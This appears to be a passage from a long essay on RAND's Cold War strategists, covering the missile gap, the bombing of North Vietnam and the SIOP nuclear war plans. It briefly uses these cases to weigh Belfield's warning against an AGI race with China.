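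- If half the missiles work, which is roughly what analysts expected of the early Soviet ICBM, the chance that all three aimed at a base fail is 1 in 8. About six bases escape, and the chance of destroying all 50 is roughly 1 in 800.
- If 80 per cent work, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 125. The attacker then has about two chances in three of destroying every base.

Improving the missile turns a hopeless attack into one that a reckless government might consider. Even then, the attacker would have to worry about forces that were not on the bases. In February 1960 the agencies concluded that a Soviet force of 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers could do severe damage to SAC, but that the Soviets would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, protected missile sites, and aircraft carriers and submarines at sea. Most of the agencies doubted that Soviet planners would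 think such a force gave them decisive superiority. So the official analysts were closer to Blackett's view than the public argument suggested.

RAND's strategists thought surviving the first blow was only one of several hurdles for a retaliatory force. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) questioned whether deterrence was "relatively easy to come by" if a country aimed only at cities and could guarantee only limited damage. Their example of such "small damage" was 10 million Russian dead. Blackett thought the prospect of far fewer deaths would deter any Soviet government. Nobody could calculate who was right about that, but events in 1961 favoured Blackett, at least about the near term, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers and couldn't have attempted the attack RAND feared.

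### Belfield's warning

Belfield, who belongs to the community of people who worry about AI, felt "a strange, gnawing sense of familiarity" when he read Ellsberg's description of RAND. He recognised the sense of mission, the blunt arguments, the long hours, the lack of diversity and the feeling of having a secret insight into the world's most urgent problem. He had heard people in his own community make the same remarks about not saving for a pension and being willing to work for nothing.

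He fears that his colleagues will one day become convinced that an opponent, most likely China, might be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They might then support an American "sprint" costing perhaps 0.4 per cent of national income a year, the peak share spent on the atomic bomb. If the opponent wasn't really sprinting, the American sprint would mainly make a dangerous technology arrive sooner, before anyone knew how to make it safe.

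Belfield gives two historical examples, the atomic bomb and the missile gap. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb thought they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. When Joseph Rotblat learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left the project, and Belfield says no other scientist did. Belfield concludes that experts should make sure a race exists before they join it, be wary when someone says the proof is secret, and remember that governments can't run such projects without them.

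The advice is good, but the resemblance in atmosphere is weak evidence that AI-risk researchers will make the same mistake. RAND had much the same atmosphere when Wohlstetter's team was studying the bomber bases, and that study found a real weakness. It is more useful to compare the sources of information. RAND's staff couldn't see that their figures came from the agency with the highest estimates. Researchers who believe that China is racing should ask who supplied the evidence and whether anyone with different interests has checked it. The warning applies much more to those who want the United States to speed up than to those who want every country to slow down, who are now a large part of the field.

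### Did the scare bring missiles forward?

Belfield argues that the false alarm did harm. He thinks experts who believed in the gap, at RAND and elsewhere, plausibly brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. He bases this figure on when the Soviet Union began its own build-up in earnest.

The chronology contradicts him on development. In February 1954 an Air Force committee chaired by von Neumann recommended speeding up the Atlas. The programme got going that summer under the Air Force general Bernard Schriever, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare. In 1955 Eisenhower gave ICBMs the highest national priority. These steps came before Sputnik, the Gaither Report or any estimate of 500 Soviet missiles. By 1959, according to the same blog, the gap was widening in America's favour. The United States deployed its first ICBMs that year, only two years after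 the scare began, so most of the work must already have been under way when it began.

The civilians still played a part, since von Neumann and others had pressed for the missile. But people were persuaded in 1954 largely because hydrogen bombs had become light enough for a missile to carry, and because they had a more general worry about Soviet progress.

Belfield's claim is more plausible for the number of missiles. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. But as Belfield himself points out, it kept building after September 1961, when officials knew there was no gap. The scare may have created a programme too big to stop, or the Air Force, Congress and the missile companies might have wanted about as many without it. Both probably played a part, and nobody has a good way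 to separate them.

He also suggests that exposing the myth made relations worse. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced American superiority in a speech that Ellsberg had helped shape. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Khrushchev may well have felt humiliated by the speech, but he had already announced the test on 17 October.

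### Hindsight and errors in the other direction

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1958 the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in rockets, and a government that ignored the danger would have risked a catastrophe. Belfield accepts that what people did around 1957 to 1959 was defensible, but he replies that better information would have been extremely valuable, and that getting it did not stop the build-up.

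The objection is fair, but some responses to an uncertain threat are much safer than others. Putting bombers on alert or sheltering them makes a surprise attack less attractive, and if the threat is imaginary, the main loss is money. Building hundreds of accurate missiles may give the other side a reason to fear an attack, as Schelling's theory implies. RAND mostly recommended protective measures. According to Kaplan, the Air Force adopted dispersal and airborne alert, which also strengthened its case for more and newer bombers, but resisted hardened shelters, which didn't help that case.

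Another reader complained that Belfield had chosen two cases that fitted his argument. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to show that imagined races are more common than real ones. His essay mentions an important case on the other side, in which American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

US intelligence agencies greatly exaggerated the Soviet missile threat to America but somewhat underestimated the threat to its allies. In February 1960 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 250 launchers in mid-1961 for missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States, and that the number would then stay level. By September 1961 they thought it had 250 to 300 and would have 350 to 450 within about two years.

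The broadest reply was Wohlstetter's "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, which disputed the common belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet strength and so drove the arms race by itself. Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts were too low, and the real number was often above even the top of the predicted range. Wohlstetter had his own reputation to defend, but anyone could check the comparison. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. An official who had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning about Soviet missiles would have been wrong for most of the next decade.

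## The case for caution: bombing North Vietnam as a bargaining signal

In Vietnam, unlike in the missile gap, American officials had a fair idea of what weapons the enemy had, but they misjudged how much he would endure. By 1964 the Viet Cong, a communist-led insurgency that North Vietnam supported and helped direct, were winning their war against the American-backed government in Saigon. Washington wanted the North's leaders in Hanoi to call them off, and some officials hoped that carefully chosen bombing would persuade them. This idea drew on the bargaining theory that civilians had worked out for two nuclear powers, though historians disagree about how much.

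### Graduated pressure

*Graduated pressure* means hurting an opponent a little, waiting to see whether he gives way, and hurting him more if he doesn't. The early blows matter mainly as a warning of later ones. A government can't threaten to destroy a city it has already destroyed, and Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most successful "when it is held in reserve".

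Schelling also coined the word *compellence* for making an opponent do something, rather than deterring him from acting. An opponent can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, without showing that he was afraid. To obey a compellent threat, he has to stop what he is doing, usually in public. Both sides then need to know how much he must do, by when, and how anyone will check. Nuclear theory was mostly about deterrence, but the bombing of North Vietnam was compellence, since it was meant to make Hanoi abandon the Viet Cong.

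Rosen, in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, traces American ideas about limited war to a small group of scholars and analysts writing in the mid-1950s, including Schelling and the political scientist Robert Osgood. By 1964 officials also had an apparent success to copy, the Cuban missile crisis. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, suggested that some of them may have modeled the pressure on Hanoi on it. He added that such crises had partly inspired Schelling's and Kahn's writings on crisis management. Officials and theorists could therefore have drawn the same lesson from the same events, so the similarity between the theory and the bombing doesn't prove that the theory led to the bombing.

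### Schelling and McNaughton

The most direct link between the theory and the Pentagon was Schelling's friendship with John McNaughton, who had worked with him on the Marshall Plan in Paris and later became a law professor at Harvard. Sent (2006) recounts in *Some Like it Cold* that Nitze offered Schelling a job as his deputy for arms control in the winter of 1960–61. Schelling turned it down, recommended McNaughton and promised to advise him. McNaughton later succeeded Nitze as an assistant secretary of defense and became one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam.

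In a 2005 article, excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, Kaplan says that Schelling played a "crucial role" in formulating the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing". In Kaplan's account, McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should want the North to stop doing, how bombing would make it obey, how anyone would know that it had obeyed, and what would keep it from starting again. They talked for more than an hour and found no plausible answer. Schelling did advise limiting the bombing to a few weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would.

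Robert Dodge's biography of Schelling, *The Strategist* (2006), vigorously challenges this account, according to Military Strategy Magazine. A more cautious view is that Schelling was a friend and consultant whose ideas presumably shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing, but how far he was involved is unclear. Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced policy, which would include policy in Vietnam. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* says flatly that he advised McNaughton on how to escalate the strikes. But the number of writers who repeat the story is weak evidence that it is true, since at least one of them, Sent, takes the exchange from Kaplan.

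Kaplan's version is also hard to reconcile with his own claim that Schelling played a crucial role. In it, Schelling could not say what the bombing should achieve, and officials ignored his one firm piece of advice. If so, he did not supply the plan, though he may still have given McNaughton the more general belief that bombing could send a message.

### Rolling Thunder

In November 1964 a group of officials set out three options for the president. The United States could carry on as before, bomb the North hard and early, or bomb it in slowly rising steps while offering to talk. McNaughton favoured the slow approach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to bomb hard and early, and had drawn up a list of 94 targets. LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff until February 1965, was the best-known advocate of heavy bombing.

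President Johnson chose the slow version. Operation Rolling Thunder began on 2 March 1965 and lasted until 31 October 1968. Clodfelter (2015), a historian of air power, explains that the bombing was supposed to move gradually northwards until it threatened the small industrial areas around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, so that Ho Chi Minh, the North's president, would see the danger to his factories and stop supporting the Viet Cong, who would then wither away. Going slowly also let Johnson watch how China, the Soviet Union and the American public reacted. He feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, so he had a reason for restraint that did not depend on bargaining theory.

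The signals did not get through as planned. In May 1965 the United States stopped bombing for five days. After the bombing resumed, Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared the pause to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper 2017) takes this story from Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official, who remarked that Rusk had not explained why the United States didn't wait longer for an answer.

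Officials also wanted the bombing to break the North's will, wreck its industry and air defences, and stop men and supplies moving south. These aims call for different targets. Sparing a factory makes sense if the threat of bombing it is meant to pressure the North, but not if the aim is to stop production. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, concludes that Rolling Thunder contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, independent, non-communist South. He attributes part of the failure to Johnson's political controls on the bombing, which came from such conflicting objectives.

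Many officers concluded that the bombing would have worked if the civilians had let the Air Force strike hard at the start. That can't be tested, but the later years of the war are some evidence against this view. Johnson gradually gave the Chiefs most of what they asked for, and by August 1967 he had authorised strikes on about 300 of the roughly 360 fixed targets they had recommended. In 1966 Jason, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, found that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. The communist forces there fought infrequently and needed only a few truckloads of outside supplies a day.

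Defenders of heavy bombing point to 1972, when President Nixon bombed the North much harder and a peace agreement followed in January 1973. But by then the North was fighting with tanks and large conventional units, which needed a lot of fuel. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, and he asked for less than Johnson had, since the agreement let northern troops stay in the South. Gradual bombing hasn't always failed. NATO escalated slowly against Serbia in 1999 and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave in, though according to Military Strategy Magazine it is still unclear why.

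In 1964 the Pentagon tested the bombing of the North in two war games, Sigma I and Sigma II. Regional experts came close to predicting Hanoi's response, and middle-ranking people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA correctly predicted that the bombing would not work. William Bundy, a senior official, thought the conclusion "too harsh". Schelling had been running political games for officials since 1958 and had helped to make the method popular. In this case it produced a better forecast than the theory did.

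### What the model assumed

Schelling set out several conditions for using force in this way, which Military Strategy Magazine lists. North Vietnam met few of them.

| What coercion requires | The case of North Vietnam |
|---|---|
| Both sides have room to negotiate | Hanoi wanted one communist Vietnam, and Washington wanted a separate non-communist South |
| The harm outweighs the gain from refusing | The North had little industry to lose, and its allies sent supplies |
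| The threat is believable | The United States had the bombers, but plainly feared a war with China |
| The promise of relief is believable | The first pause lasted five days, and the war in the South went on |
| The opponent has a clear deadline and enough time to meet it | There was no deadline, and the bombing went on for more than three and a half years |

*Arms and Influence* came out a year after the bombing began, so officials could not have checked their plans against it. But Kaplan reports that McNaughton asked Schelling about some of the issues the book covers, and the lack of answers was a reason for caution.

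An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose Hanoi values a united Vietnam at 100 points and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it fights on. Fighting on is then worth 60 points, minus the damage it expects from bombing, and giving up is worth nothing. If everything the bombers can destroy is worth 30 points to Hanoi, fighting on is still worth 30, and Hanoi should continue. On these numbers, McNaughton's slow plan and the Chiefs' fast one both fail, because the damage is too small whether the bombers do it in three weeks or three years.

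Bombing might also work by reducing Hanoi's chance of winning. If that chance fell from 60 to 25 per cent, fighting on would be worth 25 points minus 30, a net loss, and Hanoi should stop. This was the better argument for heavy bombing, but it required the bombers to cut off supplies to an army that needed very few.

Schelling later said that the Americans had wanted to convince the Viet Cong that the United States could bear more pain, but "they weren't rational". In this example Hanoi is rational, but it wants the South more than the American planners had assumed. Shipler (1997) notes that the war produced the unified communist country Hanoi had sought, without toppling Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia as Washington had feared.

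The mistake was to apply a model where its assumptions did not hold. A nuclear war between the superpowers would have done each side more harm than any gain could make up for, and each mainly wanted the other not to attack. In Vietnam, the North was fighting for its main national goal, and the United States was asking it to give up that goal in return for an end to bombing it could survive.

Governments also have to recognise a signal before they can respond. In *Reason Divorced from Reality*, Lebow (2006) argues that they recognise signals only in light of their history, culture and experience of each other, all of which Schelling left out. Lebow thinks Schelling mistook the outlook of Cold War American economists for a universal one, and so misdescribed both Cuba and Vietnam when he used them to illustrate his theory.

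The Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 while McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, was visiting South Vietnam. Officials in Washington took the attack as a challenge from Hanoi and ordered air strikes in reply. At a meeting of former enemies in Hanoi in 1997, a Vietnamese general said that local forces had planned the attack without knowing that Bundy was in the country.

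Lebow recalls that after he and Janice Gross Stein, later a well-known political scientist, heard Schelling lecture in 1965, she predicted that the bombing would fail. His account is weak evidence, since he is a friend recalling a cafeteria conversation decades later, but people could have raised the objection at the time.

### The Gouré study

RAND had meanwhile been asking captured Viet Cong why they fought. Henry Rowen, a co-author of the bomber-base study who was by then at the Pentagon, found money for the project in late 1963. Joseph Zasloff, an academic who knew Vietnam well, first wrote a paper in Washington, taking the usual view that Hanoi controlled the insurgency. In 1964 he went to Vietnam with John Donnell. They based their findings on 145 interviews with prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December, according to RAND's report on this first phase.

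The interviews changed Zasloff's mind. He and Donnell came to describe the Viet Cong as disciplined people who believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. Both men thought the movement was in effect an alternative government, and that bombing and shelling drove villagers to join it. Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010) give this account in a roundtable on *RAND in Southeast Asia*, a history by Mai Elliott, who had worked as an interviewer on the project.

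Staff officers in Saigon refused to believe them. They briefed McNaughton and Rowen in Washington weeks before Rolling Thunder began. Rowen remembered telling McNaughton afterwards that they had signed up with the side that was going to lose, and said McNaughton agreed. But McNaughton had already decided that the United States had to show it was willing to "get bloodied", because even a failed effort would reassure its allies. On that view, the bombing was partly a signal to those allies, and Hanoi's stubbornness was no reason to stop it.

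Some managers at RAND wanted research that officials could act on. Guy Pauker, a political scientist there, proposed using the interviews to find out what the Viet Cong feared. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project. He had skimmed the interviews in late 1964 and decided that the Viet Cong feared American air power most. RAND's budget for research on Vietnam rose abruptly from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force.

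Gouré said the evidence did not contain "a single case" of a Vietnamese joining the insurgents directly because bombing or shelling had harmed civilians. He thought most peasants were neutral and would cooperate with whoever controlled their area. He believed villagers blamed the Viet Cong for drawing the bombing, and he considered the flow of refugees useful because it deprived the insurgents of people and food. *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Goure, Russo and Scott, 1966) covered the second half of 1965 and went to the Pentagon office that McNaughton ran. Gouré briefed McNamara regularly, and Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, drew on his work for Johnson's speeches.

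The sample was a poor basis for optimism. Defectors' morale has already broken, and prisoners have good reason to tell their captors what they want to hear, so neither group can show how the fighters still in the field feel. Zasloff and Donnell's sample had the same problem, but their finding of high morale is more believable because it came from people who had reasons to say the opposite.

Other researchers at RAND accused Gouré of misreading the interviews, so RAND asked Konrad Kellen, who had worked in Army intelligence, to go through them again. In a recording used in the podcast episode *Saigon, 1965 with Malcolm Gladwell*, Kellen said he soon felt that Gouré was "extremely partisan", though he added that this was part of Gouré's job. In a September 1966 memorandum, he asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong when bombs fell on them. Gus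 Shubert, whom RAND sent to Saigon to investigate, found the staff demoralised and Gouré's methods shabby. Even General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, thought Gouré too optimistic. RAND pulled him out in April 1967, two years into the bombing.

RAND's internal criticism eventually worked, but far too slowly, and it could also hold back good research. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper warning that Hanoi could launch an offensive in the South. The draft was "reviewed to death" at RAND, as Martini and colleagues put it, and released only after the Tet Offensive of 1968 had proved him right. Mozingo was convinced that the reviewers did not want it to get out.

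### Brodie on his colleagues

Brodie had left RAND for the University of California by the time he published "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" in *Foreign Policy* in 1971. In it, he complained that the civilian strategists, his own colleagues, knew too little history and politics. He knew their work firsthand. When Schelling sent him an early paper on limited war in 1957, Brodie replied that he had addressed many of the same issues years before. The two continued to criticise each other's drafts in what Brodie called a "rugged friendship".

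His complaint explains why the same kind of people could do well on bomber bases and badly on Vietnam. Wohlstetter's team could look up the figures it needed, such as the range of a B-47 and the cost of a tanker. Analysts of Vietnam had to judge how much damage Hanoi would accept to unite the country, which required knowing something about the long struggle against France and what Vietnam's leaders had already sacrificed. In October 1969 six RAND researchers, including Ellsberg and Kellen, publicly called for a rapid American withdrawal. Four others, who had done considerably less work on Vietnam, replied in opposition.

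But knowing history did not guarantee good judgment. Rostow was an economic historian who had helped choose bombing targets in the Second World War. He urged strikes on North Vietnam's oil partly because attacks on oil had hurt Germany, and so applied a historical case outside the conditions in which it held, much as others did with a model. Some of the policymakers also had experience of war. In *Tempered by war*, Basha i Novosejt and McNulty (2022) examine the military experience of Rostow, McNaughton and Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, and say that each played a key part in the escalation.

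Officers had complaints too. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine recalled the civilian leaders' "almost incredible self-assurance" early in the war. But he quoted, as someone who knew better, a British veteran of the guerrilla war in Malaya, who had told him that the Americans would fail unless they kept a firm political grip on the country. That warning was closer to Brodie's point than to the Chiefs' case for more bombing.

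### Who chose the war

The strategists' best defence is that other people made the decisions. Betts points out in *Misadventure Revisited* that the United States had been getting more deeply involved in Indochina since 1950. Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* a decade later. Presidents also had their own reasons. Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, rejects the common view that Johnson depended on his advisers because he didn't understand foreign affairs. In *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he ties the war to Johnson's hopes for his domestic reforms. Bator had no direct part in Vietnam policy, but he had watched Johnson make decisions about Europe and the Soviet Union.

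Bundy (1969) said much the same in an interview. He and McNamara had favoured escalation in 1965, while George Ball, a senior State Department official, had argued against it. Bundy thought that if Johnson had sided with Ball, the president's advisers would have gone along, because "whatever the President decides will stick".

This clears the theorists of starting the war, but not of making it look easier to control than it was. Thomson's insider account, *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968), blames part of Kennedy's growing commitment on strategists and social scientists who were eager to test their theories of fighting guerrillas. Those theories differed from Schelling's, but both would naturally appeal to a president who didn't want a big war, because they implied that he could fight a small one and stop when he liked.

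The defence works better for Schelling than for McNaughton. Schelling had turned down the Pentagon job and could give advice and go back to Harvard. In 1970 he stopped advising the government in protest at the invasion of Cambodia. McNaughton took office, helped to shape the options, and went on helping to run the war after agreeing with Rowen that they had probably joined the losing side.

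## The sceptical case: how far the strategists changed American war plans

Several historians doubt that RAND's strategists had as much influence as both their admirers and their critics assume. Admirers credit the strategists with making nuclear war less likely, and critics blame them for the missile build-up and Vietnam. The most direct way to test their influence is to compare what they recommended with what American forces would have done in a nuclear war, but historians could barely attempt this until the early 1980s because the war plans were secret.

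In the summer of 1981 the Navy opened the papers of Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy when the Pentagon wrote its first combined nuclear war plan. Burr's *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004) recounts that two doctoral students, David Rosenberg and Fred Kaplan, got to the files quickly. They had to take notes by hand because the archive severely limited copying, and the Navy soon closed the files again. Kaplan used his notes in *The Wizards of Armageddon*, which is mainly about RAND's thinkers and their difficult relations with the military. Rosenberg's article "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) explained the same plan mainly by the growing power of the Strategic Air Command.

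### The first integrated plan

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, took effect on 1 April 1961. Before then, SAC, the Navy and the regional commands had planned their own nuclear strikes, often against the same targets.

A quarrel between the services shaped how the Pentagon organised the planning more than any theory did. The Navy was about to send its first Polaris missile submarines to sea, and some in the Air Force wanted SAC to command them. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force officer, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he advised his superiors to drop this demand and suggested a joint planning staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, led by SAC's commander with an admiral as his deputy. The Pentagon set up much the same arrangement, and SAC officers filled most of the posts.

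Under SIOP-62, the United States would attack with its full force if it had enough warning to strike first, or with its forces on high alert if the Soviet Union struck first.

| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Average weapons per target | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Soviet and Chinese dead, from Kaplan's research | 175 million | 285 million |
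| Soviet dead, from the Joint Chiefs | 80 million | 108 million |

Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes the June 1961 report that contains the Joint Chiefs' figures. The Chiefs expected the full attack to kill half the Soviet population, as well as about 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland, where there were Soviet air defences. Their total is well below Kaplan's, and both are probably too low, because the planners counted mainly the effects of blast and neglected those of fire. China was on the target list whether or not it had entered the war, and the commandant of the Marine Corps objected to this.

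Much of the excess came from how certain the planners wanted to be. Suppose each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target, and that weapons fail independently of one another. One weapon leaves a 40 per cent chance that the target survives, two leave 16 per cent, three leave about 6 per cent and four leave under 3 per cent. A planner therefore needs three weapons to be 90 per cent sure of destroying the target, and four to be 95 per cent sure. Across 1,000 targets, the higher requirement adds 1,000 weapons. SIOP-62 required 95 per cent for targets that directly threatened the United States. Under its rules for damage, a city like Nagasaki, which a 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945, would have needed three weapons of 80 kilotons each.

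All this destruction would not have protected the United States. The Joint Chiefs estimated that even an American first strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet forces able to attack the country.

In Rosenberg's account, intelligence officers kept finding more targets, and SAC used the growing list to ask for more weapons. The Army and Navy had serious doubts, and Burke proposed a different strategy. President Eisenhower shared their doubts. In November 1958 he complained about planning for "100 per cent pulverization" of the Soviet Union, and he later said that SIOP-62 "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he let it go ahead. Even a president who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe could not restrain SAC, so it is not surprising that RAND's consultants also failed to.

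In the early 1950s, before he joined RAND's staff, Brodie studied the Air Force's target plans as an adviser to its chief of staff. He argued against attacking cities at the start of a war. A decade later the plan was to hit cities and airfields together. This is good evidence that the civilians had little effect on war plans in the 1950s, but Rosenberg's article stops in 1960, just before some of them took jobs in the Pentagon.

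### McNamara's five options

McNamara brought others from RAND to the Pentagon besides Hitch. Enthoven worked under Hitch, Rowen joined the international security office, and Kaufmann and Ellsberg were consultants. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, McNamara was appalled by SIOP-62 and complained of its "fantastic" levels of fallout.

That spring Ellsberg drafted a memorandum asking the military to plan for smaller, selective attacks and to keep some forces in reserve. Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, sent it to the Joint Chiefs, who passed it to their commanders in May. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific, like the civilians, thought SIOP-62 excessive, partly because its fallout could reach American troops and friendly countries. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC and directed the joint planning staff, was unimpressed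 and planned to continue as before, so the Joint Chiefs issued new instructions.

The result, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, uses SAC's own secret history to show how it differed from the first plan:

| | SIOP-62 | SIOP-63 |
|---|---|---|
| Main choices | Sixteen options, which depended on how much warning there was | Five attacks, two of them pre-emptive |
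| Cities | Attacked along with military targets | Left out of the first two options |
| Reserve | The plan was to launch everything available | Some forces held back for use after the first exchange |
| Fewer forces or targets | Very little choice | Commanders could, for instance, use only SAC and Polaris |

One insider later called the new options "five choices for massive retaliation". The Joint Chiefs still required a 90 per cent chance of severely damaging nuclear sites such as bomber bases. If the president ordered attacks on cities, the aim was to significantly damage 70 per cent of the floor space in the hundred largest cities in the Soviet Union and China. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area alone.

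The historian Francis Gavin goes further, writing in War on the Rocks' *Must We Mean What We Say* that the war plan remained "almost completely unchanged" under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. That is fair about how many people the plan could have killed, but too strong about the choices it offered. In 1962 a president could, at least on paper, order an attack on Soviet nuclear forces that left out the cities, an option he did not have in 1961. The civilians pressed for this change, and it was their clearest effect on the war plan in the 1960s.

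The planners in Omaha doubted that the new choices would work. McNamara hoped that sparing Soviet cities would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones, but nobody could know whether they would accept this reasoning. A president would also need working communications to fight a controlled war, and the first explosions would probably wreck them. Local commanders might then have to improvise with whatever weapons they had left. These objections were sound, and the civilians had no good answer to them, although SAC also had an interest in keeping its plan simple and large. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, later said its people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough".

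McNamara made no systematic attempt to restructure the plan again. President Nixon was the first to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, and they were not available until the late 1970s and early 1980s. In a 1975 study of nuclear doctrine for a government commission, Rowen was still concerned with how to create workable alternatives to a massive attack, the problem he and his colleagues had brought to the Pentagon fourteen years earlier.

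RAND did contribute to the later change. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense who pushed for limited options and more accurate missiles in the 1970s, was an economist who had directed strategic studies there. But fallout from even a precise attack on military targets would have killed enormous numbers of civilians.

### The Ann Arbor speech and assured destruction

Officials' public statements changed much faster than the war plans did. On 5 May 1962 McNamara gave a secret speech, drafted by Kaufmann, to NATO's defence ministers in Athens. He gave a public version on 16 June at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. He said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's military forces, not its civilian population. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, so Soviet leaders would have "the strongest imaginable incentive" to avoid attacking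 American ones. This *no-cities* doctrine combined Kaufmann's counterforce with Schelling's idea that a threat works only while there is something left to destroy.

The counterforce doctrine was unpopular almost everywhere. The British and French disliked McNamara's dismissal of small national nuclear forces. Soviet officials could take the doctrine as a plan for a first strike, since an attack on their missiles would work best before the missiles were launched. The Air Force, however, saw that counterforce could justify a larger budget, because every new Soviet missile was a new target. By early 1963 McNamara was telling his staff not to use the doctrine to work out how many weapons to buy.

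He turned instead to *assured destruction*, the ability to do the Soviet Union unacceptable damage even after absorbing its best attack. In 1965 he defined that damage as killing a quarter to a third of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry. Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for him, published the underlying calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). It assumes a Soviet population of 247 million and counts only warheads that reach their targets.

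| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Doubling the number of warheads from 400 destroys hardly any more industry, because the first 400 have already destroyed the important factories, so the analysts treated 400 as enough. They chose the figure of a quarter of the population because it seemed sure to deter anyone and was near the point where extra weapons stopped achieving much. They did not derive it from any knowledge of what Soviet leaders would accept.

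Assured destruction was a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy, and the military did not use it to choose targets. Between 1962 and 1965 the public doctrine moved from sparing Soviet cities to measuring deterrence by the ability to destroy them, but SIOP-63 continued to shape the war plan until the mid-1970s. McNamara's speeches, taken alone, therefore overstate how much the strategists changed American war plans.

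Gavin's *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012) makes a similar case about *flexible response*, the policy of meeting a Soviet attack with whatever level of force it required, starting with conventional troops. He concludes from declassified records that worries about money undermined the policy. Keeping troops in West Germany sent dollars abroad while the Treasury was losing gold, so the Kennedy administration never committed to a serious conventional defence of Europe. The United States later reduced its forces there, although McNamara had promised to build up NATO's. In *H-Diplo Roundtable Review* (Hymans, Long and colleagues, 2013), the historian Leopoldo Nuti adds that NATO's plans still relied on massive nuclear attack after the alliance formally adopted flexible response in 1967.

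However, Gavin's evidence does not show that all of RAND's ideas failed. Austin Long, another contributor to the roundtable, notes that in Gavin's account Kennedy relied on being able to use nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces. Targeting those forces is a form of counterforce. Officials may have kept the part of Kaufmann's thinking that suited them and dropped the expensive part about conventional armies.

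Marc Trachtenberg, in *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*, argues that the strategists never resolved a tension in their theory. They wanted both sides' forces to be safe from attack, so that neither would have a reason to strike first. Many of them also wanted the United States to be able to use the risk of nuclear war to protect its allies, but that risk became less believable as Soviet forces became safer. By 1966, he argues, the field had largely run out of new ideas. He relies mostly on what the strategists wrote, including internal RAND papers, which provides little direct evidence about war plans. But his argument helps explain why their influence is hard to trace, since officials could use the same theory to support nearly opposite policies.

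### Budgets and weapons

In *Blind Oracles*, Kuklick argues that the strategists mostly justified what leaders had already chosen, though he allows some exceptions. He thinks the intellectuals with real influence were those who understood power, such as Kissinger. He compares RAND with a group of Harvard scholars and with academics who became presidential advisers. Among the book's reviewers, Heineman thought it destroyed long-held beliefs about the importance of academic ideas, while the Publishers Weekly reviewer thought it mostly reinforced the usual view.

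Kuklick's claim is hard to disprove, because a historian can nearly always find a political motive for a decision that an adviser also favoured. The best test is to look for cases where politicians followed the analysts' advice even though it hurt them politically. Some of the Pentagon's budget decisions under McNamara fit that description.

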